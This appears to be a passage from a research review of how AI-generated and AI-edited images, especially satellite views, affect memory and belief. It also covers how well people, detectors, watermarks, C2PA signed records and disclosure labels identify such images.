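The edits included adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice and changing the time of day. Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling in it, by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The results for the 12 photographs chosen for editing were:

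| Second set | False memories | Correct answers | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of AI-edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw the unedited photographs twice still got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, so that share is ordinary error. The AI edits raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points, or one and a half photographs out of 12, which is a large effect (about 0.8 standard deviations). Videos of the edited photographs raised it by almost 20 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The groups did about equally well on the other 12 photographs, which were unedited for everyone, so differences in memory between the groups are unlikely to explain these results.

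The evidence about motion is weaker. Animating the unedited photographs did not significantly increase false memories. Animating the edited ones significantly reduced correct answers. False memories also rose, from 31.4 to 38.7 percent, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not list that rise among their significant differences.

They also broke down the results by what the AI had changed. For edits to the environment, such as backgrounds, weather and buildings, false memories rose from 9.5 percent with the unedited photographs to 24.8 percent with edited ones and 33.3 percent with videos. These edits are the most similar to what a generator does to a satellite view. This analysis was exploratory and used only a few photographs.

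The participants had to distinguish two versions of a scene that they had seen minutes apart. People using Google Earth's generator also saw two versions, but they had typed the change themselves. The participants knew only that the second set was "AI-enhanced", not what was different. The experiment is therefore a better guide to changes that nobody requested, such as a roofline that moves when a planner asks for trees.

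### Ease of imagining and forgotten sources

Psychologists have several explanations for these effects, one of which is that pictures make things easier to imagine. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes the usual account, in which a related picture makes a claim easier to process and brings related ideas to mind, and people mistake this ease for familiarity or truth. This account fits the finding that a few words about John Key worked as well as his photograph.

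People may also forget where a detail came from. According to the source-monitoring framework, a widely used theory of memory errors, people judge where a mental image came from partly by how vivid and familiar it feels. Someone who clearly pictures a tower at a Roman site might conclude that it was in the photograph of the ruins, when it was only in the generated view.

People can also forget which of their own work they made with AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people who had worked on problems with and without AI, and found that they misremembered which ideas and texts they had produced alone. The task involved writing, so it only suggests that someone who finds an old generated map view in a folder might forget that AI generated it.

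A third explanation is that viewers believe the picture because they consider it good evidence. In *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, Nash, Wade and Brewer tried to distinguish between these explanations. They filmed 60 people copying a researcher's simple actions. Two days later, the participants watched video clips that included two actions they had never performed, such as saluting or clicking their fingers. One group saw doctored footage of themselves apparently watching the researcher do these actions. Another saw the same footage with their own half of the screen covered. The remaining group saw a stranger perform the actions in a different room.

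Even the clips of the stranger made people more inclined to believe and remember that they had performed the extra actions themselves. Familiarity is the likely cause, since those clips were no evidence of what the participants had done. Footage that included the participants had a much larger effect, more than 1.2 standard deviations above that of either other kind, which suggests that its value as evidence mattered most. Footage of the original researcher and room had no more effect than footage of the stranger, which counts against the idea that matching scenery helps people imagine the event. But with only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Nash and colleagues also acknowledge that the more convincing footage may have been more familiar because of its extra detail.

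American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes an experiment in which people saw a mix of real photographs and AI images, then later saw them again alongside new ones. People found the images they had seen before more credible, so a generated view could become more believable by appearing in several feeds.

Varying the delay would help distinguish between the explanations. If pictures work by making things easy to imagine, the effect should appear at once, and a verbal description should produce it too. If people forget the source, errors should increase over days, and participants should pick the wrong picture when researchers ask where they saw a detail. The obvious fakes of the royal wedding affected people within moments, probably too soon for them to have forgotten the missing wheel.

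### The same picture in a different setting

There is less evidence on whether a picture's surroundings make it more believable. Newman and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Kelly and Nace, who found that people trusted photographs even when they distrusted the publication, such as the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. If that is still true, a respected map may add little, because viewers would believe the picture anyway. But people in 1994 had seen far fewer convincing fakes, and viewers who now doubt pictures in general may rely more on where they find them.

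*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI images that imitate trusted formats, including news pages, official notices and dashboards. By majority vote, human annotators identified 63 percent of them as AI-generated and wrongly flagged 27 percent of real images. The formats may have helped the fakes pass as real, but the annotators did not see the same content without them, so the test can't show how much difference they made. The annotators also judged whether the images were AI-generated, not whether their claims were true.

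None of these experiments compares a generated view inside a map, satellite viewer or archive with the same view on its own, and none measures how much people trust satellite images. Henk van Ess's argument that a fake gains credibility from the map it appears in therefore rests on indirect evidence. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point that correct details, such as a real street sign, can make an invented event harder to spot. They also caution that experimental results must be tested separately before anyone applies them to other uses.

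### Time, stakes and the chance to check

Most participants in these studies answered within minutes. The balloon experiment lasted up to 16 days, but at the end the interviewer revealed that one of the photographs was fake. Researchers who deceive people normally have to tell them afterwards, so they can't wait five years to see whether the belief lasts.

Participants also had little to lose. A student suffers no consequences for overestimating injuries at a march. An editor who publishes a false satellite view may have to retract a story, and so has more reason to be careful, but may also be working to a deadline.

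The largest gap in this research is how people respond when they can check what they see. Newman and colleagues wanted participants to answer in seconds, and Sacchi and colleagues asked people not to look back at the photograph. The online magazine *Slate* worked with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus on a large experiment with doctored political pictures, one of which showed Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the false events. The Association for Psychological Science's *Remember When?* reports that the journalist William Saletan worried beforehand that readers would spoil the results by looking the events up. People open maps and archives to look things up, so the checking that experimenters try to prevent is the behaviour that matters most in a reference tool.

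### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether a map makes people believe a faked image by showing them the same fake bomb damage inside and outside a Google Earth window. A second experiment could test what people remember from reconstructions. Researchers would generate a view of each of ten little-known Roman sites as it might have looked in antiquity. An archaeologist would then list which details in each view are supported by excavation, such as a row of columns, and which the model invented, such as a tower.

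Everyone would see the ruins as they are today. One group would also explore the generated views in a working satellite viewer, with coordinates and a before-and-after button. A second group would see the generated views on a news page, a third would see them on a blank background, and a control group would see only the ruins. For each detail, participants would say whether archaeologists had found evidence of it and where they themselves had seen it. They would answer for five of the sites immediately and for the other five a week later.

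The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in belief in the tower from 50 to 60 percent. If a fifth of the participants dropped out before the second test, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 2,000 in total. With groups of 50, like those of Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a difference must be at least about 0.56 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

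In the second test, a random half of each group could use the web and would earn money for correct answers, while software recorded which sites they looked up. If people who used the satellite viewer believed in the tower more from the start than those who saw it on a blank background, the viewer would be persuasive. If the difference appeared only after a week, and people remembered the tower as part of the present-day ruins, forgetting the source would be the better explanation. If the difference disappeared among people who could use the web and earn money for correct answers, those most at risk would be people who see a screenshot in passing and have no reason to look further.

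## Whether people, detectors and watermarks can tell generated images from real ones

Someone who sees a screenshot usually has only the picture to judge by. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated image that showed Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail halted trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services, according to Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. Stopping the trains was sensible, because a collapsed bridge is far worse than a delay, but it would have been unnecessary if somebody could have quickly and reliably recognised the image as AI-generated.

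### What people notice

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, used a public website to test whether people could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgements. The pictures showed people, from close-up portraits to candid group shots. The generated ones came from Midjourney 5 and 6, Adobe Firefly Image 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion.

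In the main part of the test, people correctly identified 76 percent of generated pictures and 74 percent of real ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. These were fairly difficult cases, because the team had picked its 450 generated images from more than 3,000 for their realism and excluded from the analysis any picture that over 90 percent of people judged correctly.

People who saw a generated picture for one second were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those who had 20 seconds. Someone scrolling through a feed sees each picture for closer to one second than 20.

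Recognition also depended on which picture was chosen. The team later reran its prompts without selecting the best results. Among 12 new images from one prompt, the share of people who recognised each as AI-generated ranged from 42 percent for the most convincing to 83 percent for the least, so a forger can fool more people by generating a dozen pictures and posting only the best one.

People scored lower in an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12,500 players made roughly 287,000 judgements in early August 2024 and got 62 percent right. About two-thirds of the pictures shown were generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 percent. The generators included DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6, Stable Diffusion 3 and Amazon's Titan.

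The quiz is more relevant to maps because it included places. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. They also did worse than chance on real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. These photographs are much like a genuine satellite view with one added missile silo, since nearly everything in both is real.

The picture players misjudged most often was an authentic photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6 percent recognised as real. Roca and colleagues attribute this to its unusual light and colours, and to a fast shutter speed that made a helicopter's rotor blades look frozen.

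How well people tell generated images from real ones depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54 percent on deliberately difficult images, with the fakes made in Midjourney. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, describes the earlier research as mixed and cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance.

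Both large tests used models that are now more than two years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that generated content has since become harder to recognise. It illustrates the progress with images from a series of models, from DALL-E 2 in March 2022 to Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, all given the same prompt for a person presenting a diagram of cell division.

In the website test, about 61 percent of the comments explaining a judgement mentioned anatomy, such as strange fingers or eyes. These cues disappear as models get better at drawing hands, which may explain why people's scores would fall. In 2025, Roca and colleagues already thought their figure probably overstated people's current ability. Neither their test nor the website test can show how far it has fallen. Anatomical cues also don't help people judge satellite views, where hands aren't visible.

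### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Professionals might do better with training. In 2024, an expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson using 50 generated pictures and 7 real ones. It covered signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 different ones afterwards. One group started with set A and finished with set B, while the other group did the reverse. The regression coefficients that Kamali and colleagues published for this experiment imply the following scores:

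| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

Kamali and colleagues estimate the benefit of training at 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), but this figure mainly reflects the fact that set A was easier. They subtracted one group's change, from 72 to 73 percent, from the other's, from 68 to 78 percent. Both groups had the lesson, so the subtraction largely cancels out its effect.

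Comparing each set with itself gives a gain of 5 or 6 points. By the same method, analysts improved by about 8 points on generated pictures and 3 points on real ones, but Kamali and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from real pictures. A separate analysis in their study, which averages the two groups, supports the smaller figure. It found a statistically significant improvement in analysts' ability to tell real from generated pictures.

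The lesson therefore probably helped, but by less than the headline figure. Some of the gain could also have come from practice, since no group judged both sets without a lesson in between. The pictures came from the same 2024 collection as the website test and all showed people, so an analyst who learned to notice waxy skin would need different training for satellite imagery.

### Judging views from above

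Two studies have tested people on overhead images. In *Evaluation of synthetic aerial imagery using unconditional generative adversarial networks*, Yates, Hart and colleagues (2022) showed 94 people 100 pairs of small aerial images and asked which image in each pair was fake. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is an older kind of generator in which one neural network makes pictures, another classifies pictures as real or generated, and training improves both.

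Participants picked the fake 68 percent of the time. They did slightly better with towns (70 percent) than with countryside (66 percent), probably because warped roofs and roads stand out more than an odd patch of trees. The 60 people who reported little experience with such imagery averaged 63 percent and the 8 with a lot of experience averaged 84 percent, but the second group is too small to show how much experience helps.

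Choosing from a pair is easier than judging a single image, because viewers can compare the two and know that exactly one is fake. A standard model of perception can estimate the difference. It assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of how fake it looks, with some random error, and that fakes score higher on average by a distance d′, measured in standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracies are:

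pairs: Φ(d′/√2)

single images: Φ(d′/2)

A score of 68 percent on pairs implies a d′ of about 0.66, which corresponds to 63 percent on single images if viewers have no general tendency to answer "real" or "fake".

Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, had 447 people recruited online rate 3,202 images of nuclear power plants, including 202 real ones, from 1 (unrealistic) to 5 (realistic). The real images averaged 3.75, and those from the most convincing of six generation methods averaged 3.50. All six methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model. Participants only rated realism, so the study doesn't show how many of the generated images they would have identified as fake.

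When Nguyen and colleagues made the model follow a particular layout of buildings, the average ratings fell to between 2.29 and 3.02. A forger in 2024 who needed a specific power plant would have had to accept a less convincing picture. Editors like the one in Google Earth probably avoid much of this problem because they start from a real view.

Yates and colleagues suggest looking for distinctive landmarks, such as a sports stadium, because their generator rarely produced any. This works for spotting a wholly invented town but not an edited view of a real one, which would still contain its stadium.

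### The false views of Tacoma

Software can measure properties of an image that people don't notice. In 2021, the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues built one of the first detectors for fake satellite images, and they had to make the fakes themselves. According to GIJN's *Deepfake Geography*, they used maps and satellite images of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing.

The researchers' generator, CycleGAN, learned what Seattle looks like from above, including its low buildings and greenery. They then gave it a street map of Tacoma, and it generated a satellite view from the map in the style of Seattle. A second version, in the style of Beijing, had taller buildings and dark shadows. In both versions, the roads and buildings stayed roughly where they are in the real Tacoma.

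An untrained viewer might mistake the strange colours and shadows in a generated satellite image for poor image quality. Zhao and colleagues calculated 26 features of each picture, according to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021). Some came from colour histograms, which count how many pixels fall into each range of brightness or colour. Others described spatial patterns or frequencies (how rapidly brightness changes from one pixel to the next). A generator can put every road in the right place and still produce an unusual mix of colours or too much very fine detail.

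Open Forum reports that the detector was 94 percent accurate on "a particular kind of faked satellite imagery". That figure may not apply to images from other generators, because the software learned how CycleGAN's pictures of Tacoma differ from real ones, and a different generator may leave different traces.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compares two kinds of neural network on about 138,000 real and fake satellite images. A convolutional network scans a picture through small windows and gradually combines what it finds into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, here 16 pixels wide, and relates each square to all the others. This should help it detect identical patches of forest that are far apart, or a road that leads nowhere.

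The transformer classified 95.11 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02 percent for the convolutional network. The convolutional network sometimes flagged genuine images of deserts and cloudy ocean, which contain little structure for it to use.

These scores come from tests on fakes similar to those in the training data. Nearly all the generated images came from StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, both older designs, and Yerzhanuly drew the test images from the same two collections as the training images. A detector can therefore score well without learning anything that helps it detect images from other generators.

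*TerraDiT* (2026), which introduces a new generator of satellite images, shows how easy it can be to detect fakes from a known generator. Its developers trained a separate detector for each generator they compared, using a tiny network with one convolutional layer. For images from Stable Diffusion XL, these detectors scored between 93 and 99 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged images that are fake. Since such a simple network can do this well after training on one generator, a high score on known fakes isn't strong evidence that a detector will recognise new ones.

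Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested newer generators directly. They took four detectors published in 2026 and compared their accuracy on two established collections, GenImage and UFD, with their accuracy on images from OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2:

| Detector | GenImage | UFD | GPT Image2 | Nano Banana2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
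| LTD | 91.6% | 96.9% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| PGC | 98.3% | 90.6% | 57.2% | 72.8% |
| GAPL | 96.7% | 97.2% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| IAPL | 96.7% | 95.6% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

The new generators only partly explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues also shrank, compressed and slightly blurred the images to imitate what happens to them online, and they included documents, receipts and web pages as well as natural scenes. But people who check pictures from social media face the same combination of difficulties.

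PGC flagged as generated 80.6 percent of the real photographs of scenes, animals, buildings and similar subjects, but only 38.9 percent of GPT Image2's pictures of such subjects. Among these images, a flag from PGC would therefore be evidence that a picture was real.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a new detector on about half of their collection. It correctly classified 88 to 96 percent of the other half, depending on image type and generator. Developers can therefore train a detector to recognize a new generator's images, but only after collecting some of them. *GDD*, a dataset published in November 2026, should help with satellite views. It contains wholly synthetic images from eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, two versions of FLUX.2 and four models designed for or adapted to satellite imagery. Researchers can train a detector on images from some of the generators and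 test it on images from the rest.

Copying an image can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as a change of generator. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested detectors on original images, images that had passed through online services, and "re-digitized" ones, such as photographs of a screen. Among the detectors Jia and colleagues list, one with an overall accuracy of 89.6 percent scored 64.3 percent on re-digitized images, and another fell from 79.4 to 1.4 percent. A score as low as 1.4 percent suggests that it counts only generated images and that the detector called almost all of them real.

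### Asking a chatbot

Many people check images with a chatbot instead of a specialised detector. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), an investigation for the news agency AFP, reports that Google's AI search mode identified a fabricated photograph as authentic. The photograph, which a web developer had made with Nano Banana, seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's Gemini made the same mistake with a fake protest scene from Pakistan-administered Kashmir that Gemini itself had generated.

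A chatbot that answers by looking at a picture has the same difficulty as a person, since the picture looks real. A company can also connect its chatbot to a watermark check, which is much more reliable for pictures that carry the watermark it detects. The user may not know whether the chatbot used that check.

### When most pictures are real

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags an image as fake, if fakes are rare. The transformer in Yerzhanuly's test had an overall score of 95.11 percent. If a newsroom checked 10,000 satellite images, 1 percent of them fake, with a detector that was right that often on both real and fake images, it would correctly flag about 95 fakes and wrongly flag about 484 real images.

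There are 100 fakes, and the detector catches about 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 4.89 percent of the 9,900 real images, or about 484. That makes 579 alarms in total, of which only 95 are correct:

95 / (95 + 484) ≈ 16%

An editor who accused the sender of forgery every time the detector flagged an image would be wrong about five times out of six. The detector still saves a lot of work, because staff can examine 579 images instead of 10,000 and miss only about 5 fakes. Jia and colleagues write that a detector's score may be enough to decide what to review first but still far too weak for a public accusation.

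The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common fakes are:

| Share of images that are fake | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which about half of the images are fake, so their results resemble the bottom row. An investigator who already has reasons to doubt a picture, such as an anonymous source and a surprising claim, may also be near the bottom of the table. Someone who screens an entire archive is probably near the top.

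If a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph of a desert as generated, running it again will produce the same error. A second detector adds information only if it makes different mistakes, and two detectors trained on the same collections may well misclassify the same genuine photographs.

### A hidden mark in the pixels

Detectors look for traces that generators leave by accident. A company that runs a generator can also add a trace on purpose, such as a hidden watermark.

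The software first creates a secret pattern w, which assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel. It then adds a small multiple of the pattern to the picture x:

y = x + a·w

If a is 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, every pixel becomes one step lighter or darker, which nobody will notice. To check a picture later, software that knows the pattern subtracts the average brightness, multiplies what is left at each pixel by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the results over all n pixels:

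S = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)·wᵢ

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values nearly cancel out, so S is close to 0. In a marked picture, the added pattern lines up with itself, so S is close to 1. Chance makes S vary by about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of brightness in the picture and n is the number of pixels. With a million pixels and a spread of 50, this variation is about 0.05, so a marked picture's score is about 20 times larger.

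Cropping weakens a mark because the score varies more by chance when fewer pixels remain. With only 10,000 pixels, the chance variation rises to 0.5. A score of 1 is then only twice as large, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Compression can also weaken the mark, because it saves space partly by discarding faint detail.

Google's Nano Banana models add a watermark called SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, to their pictures. SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One makes small changes to the pixels, and the other detects them. Google DeepMind trained the two together so that the changes would be hard to see but survive common alterations such as cropping, resizing, colour adjustment and JPEG compression. The detecting network gives a confidence level, so whoever runs the check must decide how high it has to be for an image to count as watermarked.

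Because the mark is in the pixels, an ordinary screenshot usually copies it. The mark may be lost if the screenshot shows the picture at a very small size, or if several apps have compressed it since. Jia and colleagues define a mark's durability as the chance that a checker can still find it after the changes a picture is likely to go through. A durability of 0.9 means that the checker can still find it nine times in ten. Each figure applies to one way of sharing the picture, so a mark may be very durable in email and much less so on a platform that shrinks every upload.

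A SynthID mark is strong evidence that a participating generator processed a picture, but it doesn't show which parts the generator invented. A real photograph of a church that has been sharpened by a model can carry the same mark as a picture of an imaginary church. Someone could therefore try to discredit a real photograph by circulating a processed copy. The remedy is to find the original, since a mark on the copy doesn't show whether the church existed.

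### A signed record in the file

A watermark can hold very little information. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a fuller history. Products often call these records Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard takes these steps:

1. It writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which software made it, when, and what edits followed. It can use IPTC's terms to state that a generative model created the picture.
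2. It runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It stores the signed record, called a manifest, in the file, with a certificate that identifies the signer.

When someone opens the file, a compatible viewer recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, the image has changed since the signer approved it. The viewer then uses the public key that matches the signer's private key to confirm that nobody has altered the record. Finally, it checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. A record can pass the first two checks and fail the third, which means it is intact but comes from an unknown signer.

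An honest edit can preserve the record of where an image came from. Suppose a satellite company signs an image of a port, and a newspaper crops it in compatible software. The software creates a new record that lists the crop and includes the satellite company's record as the source. A reader can then see who supplied the image and what the newspaper did to it. Whether readers check this information, and what they conclude from it, are separate questions.

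The signature shows who vouches for the record, but it can't show that the record is complete or that the scene is genuine. If someone points a compatible camera at a screen showing the generated street in Pompeii, the camera can sign a valid record of that photograph. Jia and colleagues also point out that a valid record can support the chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture took place.

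A signed record is precise but easy to lose. A screenshot does not include it, and many websites discard it when they make smaller copies of uploaded pictures. Even if a site kept the record, compression would change the image data, so the hash would no longer match unless the site signed a new record.

The C2PA standard offers a partial solution. A publisher can keep a copy of the record in an online database and hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. Software can also search the database using a visual fingerprint, a summary of the picture's appearance that changes little under compression. Someone with only a screenshot might then be able to recover the record, but only if the publisher stored it, the database is still online, and the watermark or fingerprint survived.

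| | Hidden watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The pixels | The file, sometimes with a copy in a database |
| After an exact copy | Remains | Remains |
| After compression | Usually remains | Often lost or no longer valid |
| After a screenshot | Usually remains | Lost, unless a database search finds it |
| What a positive result shows | A participating generator processed the picture | Who signed the record and what they declared |

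### When a check finds nothing

A checker may find no watermark in a picture because a camera took it, but also because the generator never added one, the watermark did not survive, or the checker was made for a different system. Developers of open models can release software that adds no watermark, and anyone who downloads an open model controls the program that runs it.

The absence of a watermark can be weak evidence that an image is real, as some invented figures show. Suppose half of the newsroom's 100 fakes come from generators that add a watermark the newsroom can check, and 80 percent of those marks survive. The check finds 40 fakes. The other 9,960 images show no mark, and 60 of them are fake. An unmarked image therefore has a 0.6 percent chance of being fake, compared with 1 percent before the check.

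If an investigator initially thought a picture was as likely to be fake as real, the same empty result from a watermark check would lower the probability of a fake from 50 to about 38 percent. But a deliberate forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so if the picture comes from one, the result should not change the investigator's mind at all.

Investigators can conclude even less from a missing signed record when the image is from a satellite. The archives they search for comparison images go back decades, long before the C2PA standard existed, so a genuine 2014 image of a military base will normally have no signed record from when it was taken. A satellite company could sign its old images now, but the signature would show only that the company vouches for the file today.

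## Experiments on labels, and what disclosure rules require

Few people will check an image for a hidden watermark or open its signed record. They are more likely to notice a disclosure label, which is text or an icon on or near the image stating that AI helped make it. Some companies and lawmakers want these labels to describe how an image was made, while others want them to warn viewers that it may mislead them.

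An image can need an AI label without needing a warning that it may mislead, or the reverse. A teacher's generated view of Pompeii may mislead nobody in the class, but the label "AI-generated" is still accurate. The satellite images that Russia presented after the downing of MH17 were, if Bellingcat is right, mostly genuine photographs with false dates. An AI label would not have addressed the false dates, but a warning would have been useful.

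### Choosing the words

Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested possible labels on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each participant was given one of nine terms, such as "AI generated", "synthetic" or "edited", an average of roughly 570 people per term. Participants then read descriptions of 20 kinds of content and decided whether their term applied to each.

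People applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" mainly to content made with AI. They applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" mainly to misleading content, whether or not AI was used to make it. They did not closely associate "synthetic", "edited" or "not real" with either kind of content. Answers were similar across age, education and familiarity with AI, but not always across languages. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas English, Portuguese and Spanish speakers took it to mean automation.

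"AI-generated" therefore describes content clearly without giving a clear warning. The results also support IPTC's decision to leave "deepfake" out of its vocabulary. None of the nine terms indicates how much evidence supports a reconstruction, which is what archaeologists most want visitors to know.

### Effects on belief and sharing

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some participants saw the post alone, and others saw it with one of several labels in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

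Every label reduced belief. These are some of the effects, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, 3,223 people | AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| October 2023 | Manipulated | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| October 2023 | False | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| December 2023, 4,356 people | Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
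| December 2023 | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

An effect of 0.14 would move a person from the 50th percentile for belief to about the 44th, and an effect of 0.34 would move them to about the 37th. Both changes are modest, given that all the images were misleading.

The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on sharing in either experiment. In the first, the other three labels reduced people's stated willingness to share. Labels in general also made people slightly less interested in finding out more about the subject. That could be a drawback in a reference tool, where a good label would prompt doubtful users to check the original image or another source.

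Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments in which AI labels on political images changed people's beliefs about how the images were made, but not about whether they were true. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* found that labels had limited impact overall, and that the impact varied with context. The visibility of the labels may explain some of the disagreement. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the banner at first, even though they had only one post to look at.

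Nearly all experiments on labels ask people to report their own judgments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that these reports can't show whether a label changes what people see in an image or what they are willing to say about it.

### Labels as a shortcut

Because every image in the American experiments was misleading, a participant who distrusted everything would have done very well. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed a harder test. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each, with six posts of each of these kinds:

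- a true claim with a photograph or other human-made image
- a false claim with a human-made image
- a true claim with an AI image
- a false claim with an AI image

One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the top-right corner of every AI image. In the remaining group, a third of the images were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

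People rejected 84.9 percent of the false claims that came with AI images when the images were labeled, and 82.1 percent when they were not. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, the groups with labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

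Participants seem to have taken a label to mean that a claim was false, and no label to mean that it was true. Labeling AI-generated images might therefore have made the Russian satellite images more convincing, because they would probably have had no label. A label could also lead people to doubt an archaeologist's well-supported house plan because it was rendered with AI.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real examples of true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true. People may react differently to AI images made to illustrate a true story. But Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a similar effect with text. Among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person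 or an AI had written them. Participants assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely by itself.

If viewers make the same assumption about maps, a label on a partly edited view may lead them to doubt the unedited parts too. For the planner's street, a label such as "AI added the trees; the street is from 2025 imagery" would be more useful, as long as the model changed nothing else.

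### Design and provenance displays

Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs that differed in tone, colour and icons, position and level of detail. Each of the 911 participants saw social media posts with one of the designs or with no label. According to a summary by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, all the labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but how much people trusted the label depended on its design. None of the designs changed how people said they would engage with the posts.

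With ten designs and a group without labels, the experiment had only about 83 people per group. Groups that small can miss differences between two designs of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, and every effect of labels on belief in the American experiments was smaller than that. The experiment is good evidence that design affects trust in labels, but it can't reliably identify the best position for a label.

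A provenance display goes further than a label by showing a picture's history, such as who made it and what edits followed. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested such displays with 595 people in the United States and Britain. The C2PA, which publishes the standard for signed records, funded the work. Provenance information often made people more doubtful of deceptive images, especially when it showed that an image combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people disbelieved honest images.

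People confused whether the record was in order with whether the picture was trustworthy. This could easily happen if a newspaper shrinks a signed satellite view of a port. Viewing software that displays "invalid" is correct about the record, but a reader might conclude that the port is fake.

### Influence that survives a warning

Some people believe a label and still let the content influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with deepfake videos in which a person appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. In three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each, some people first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of them still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

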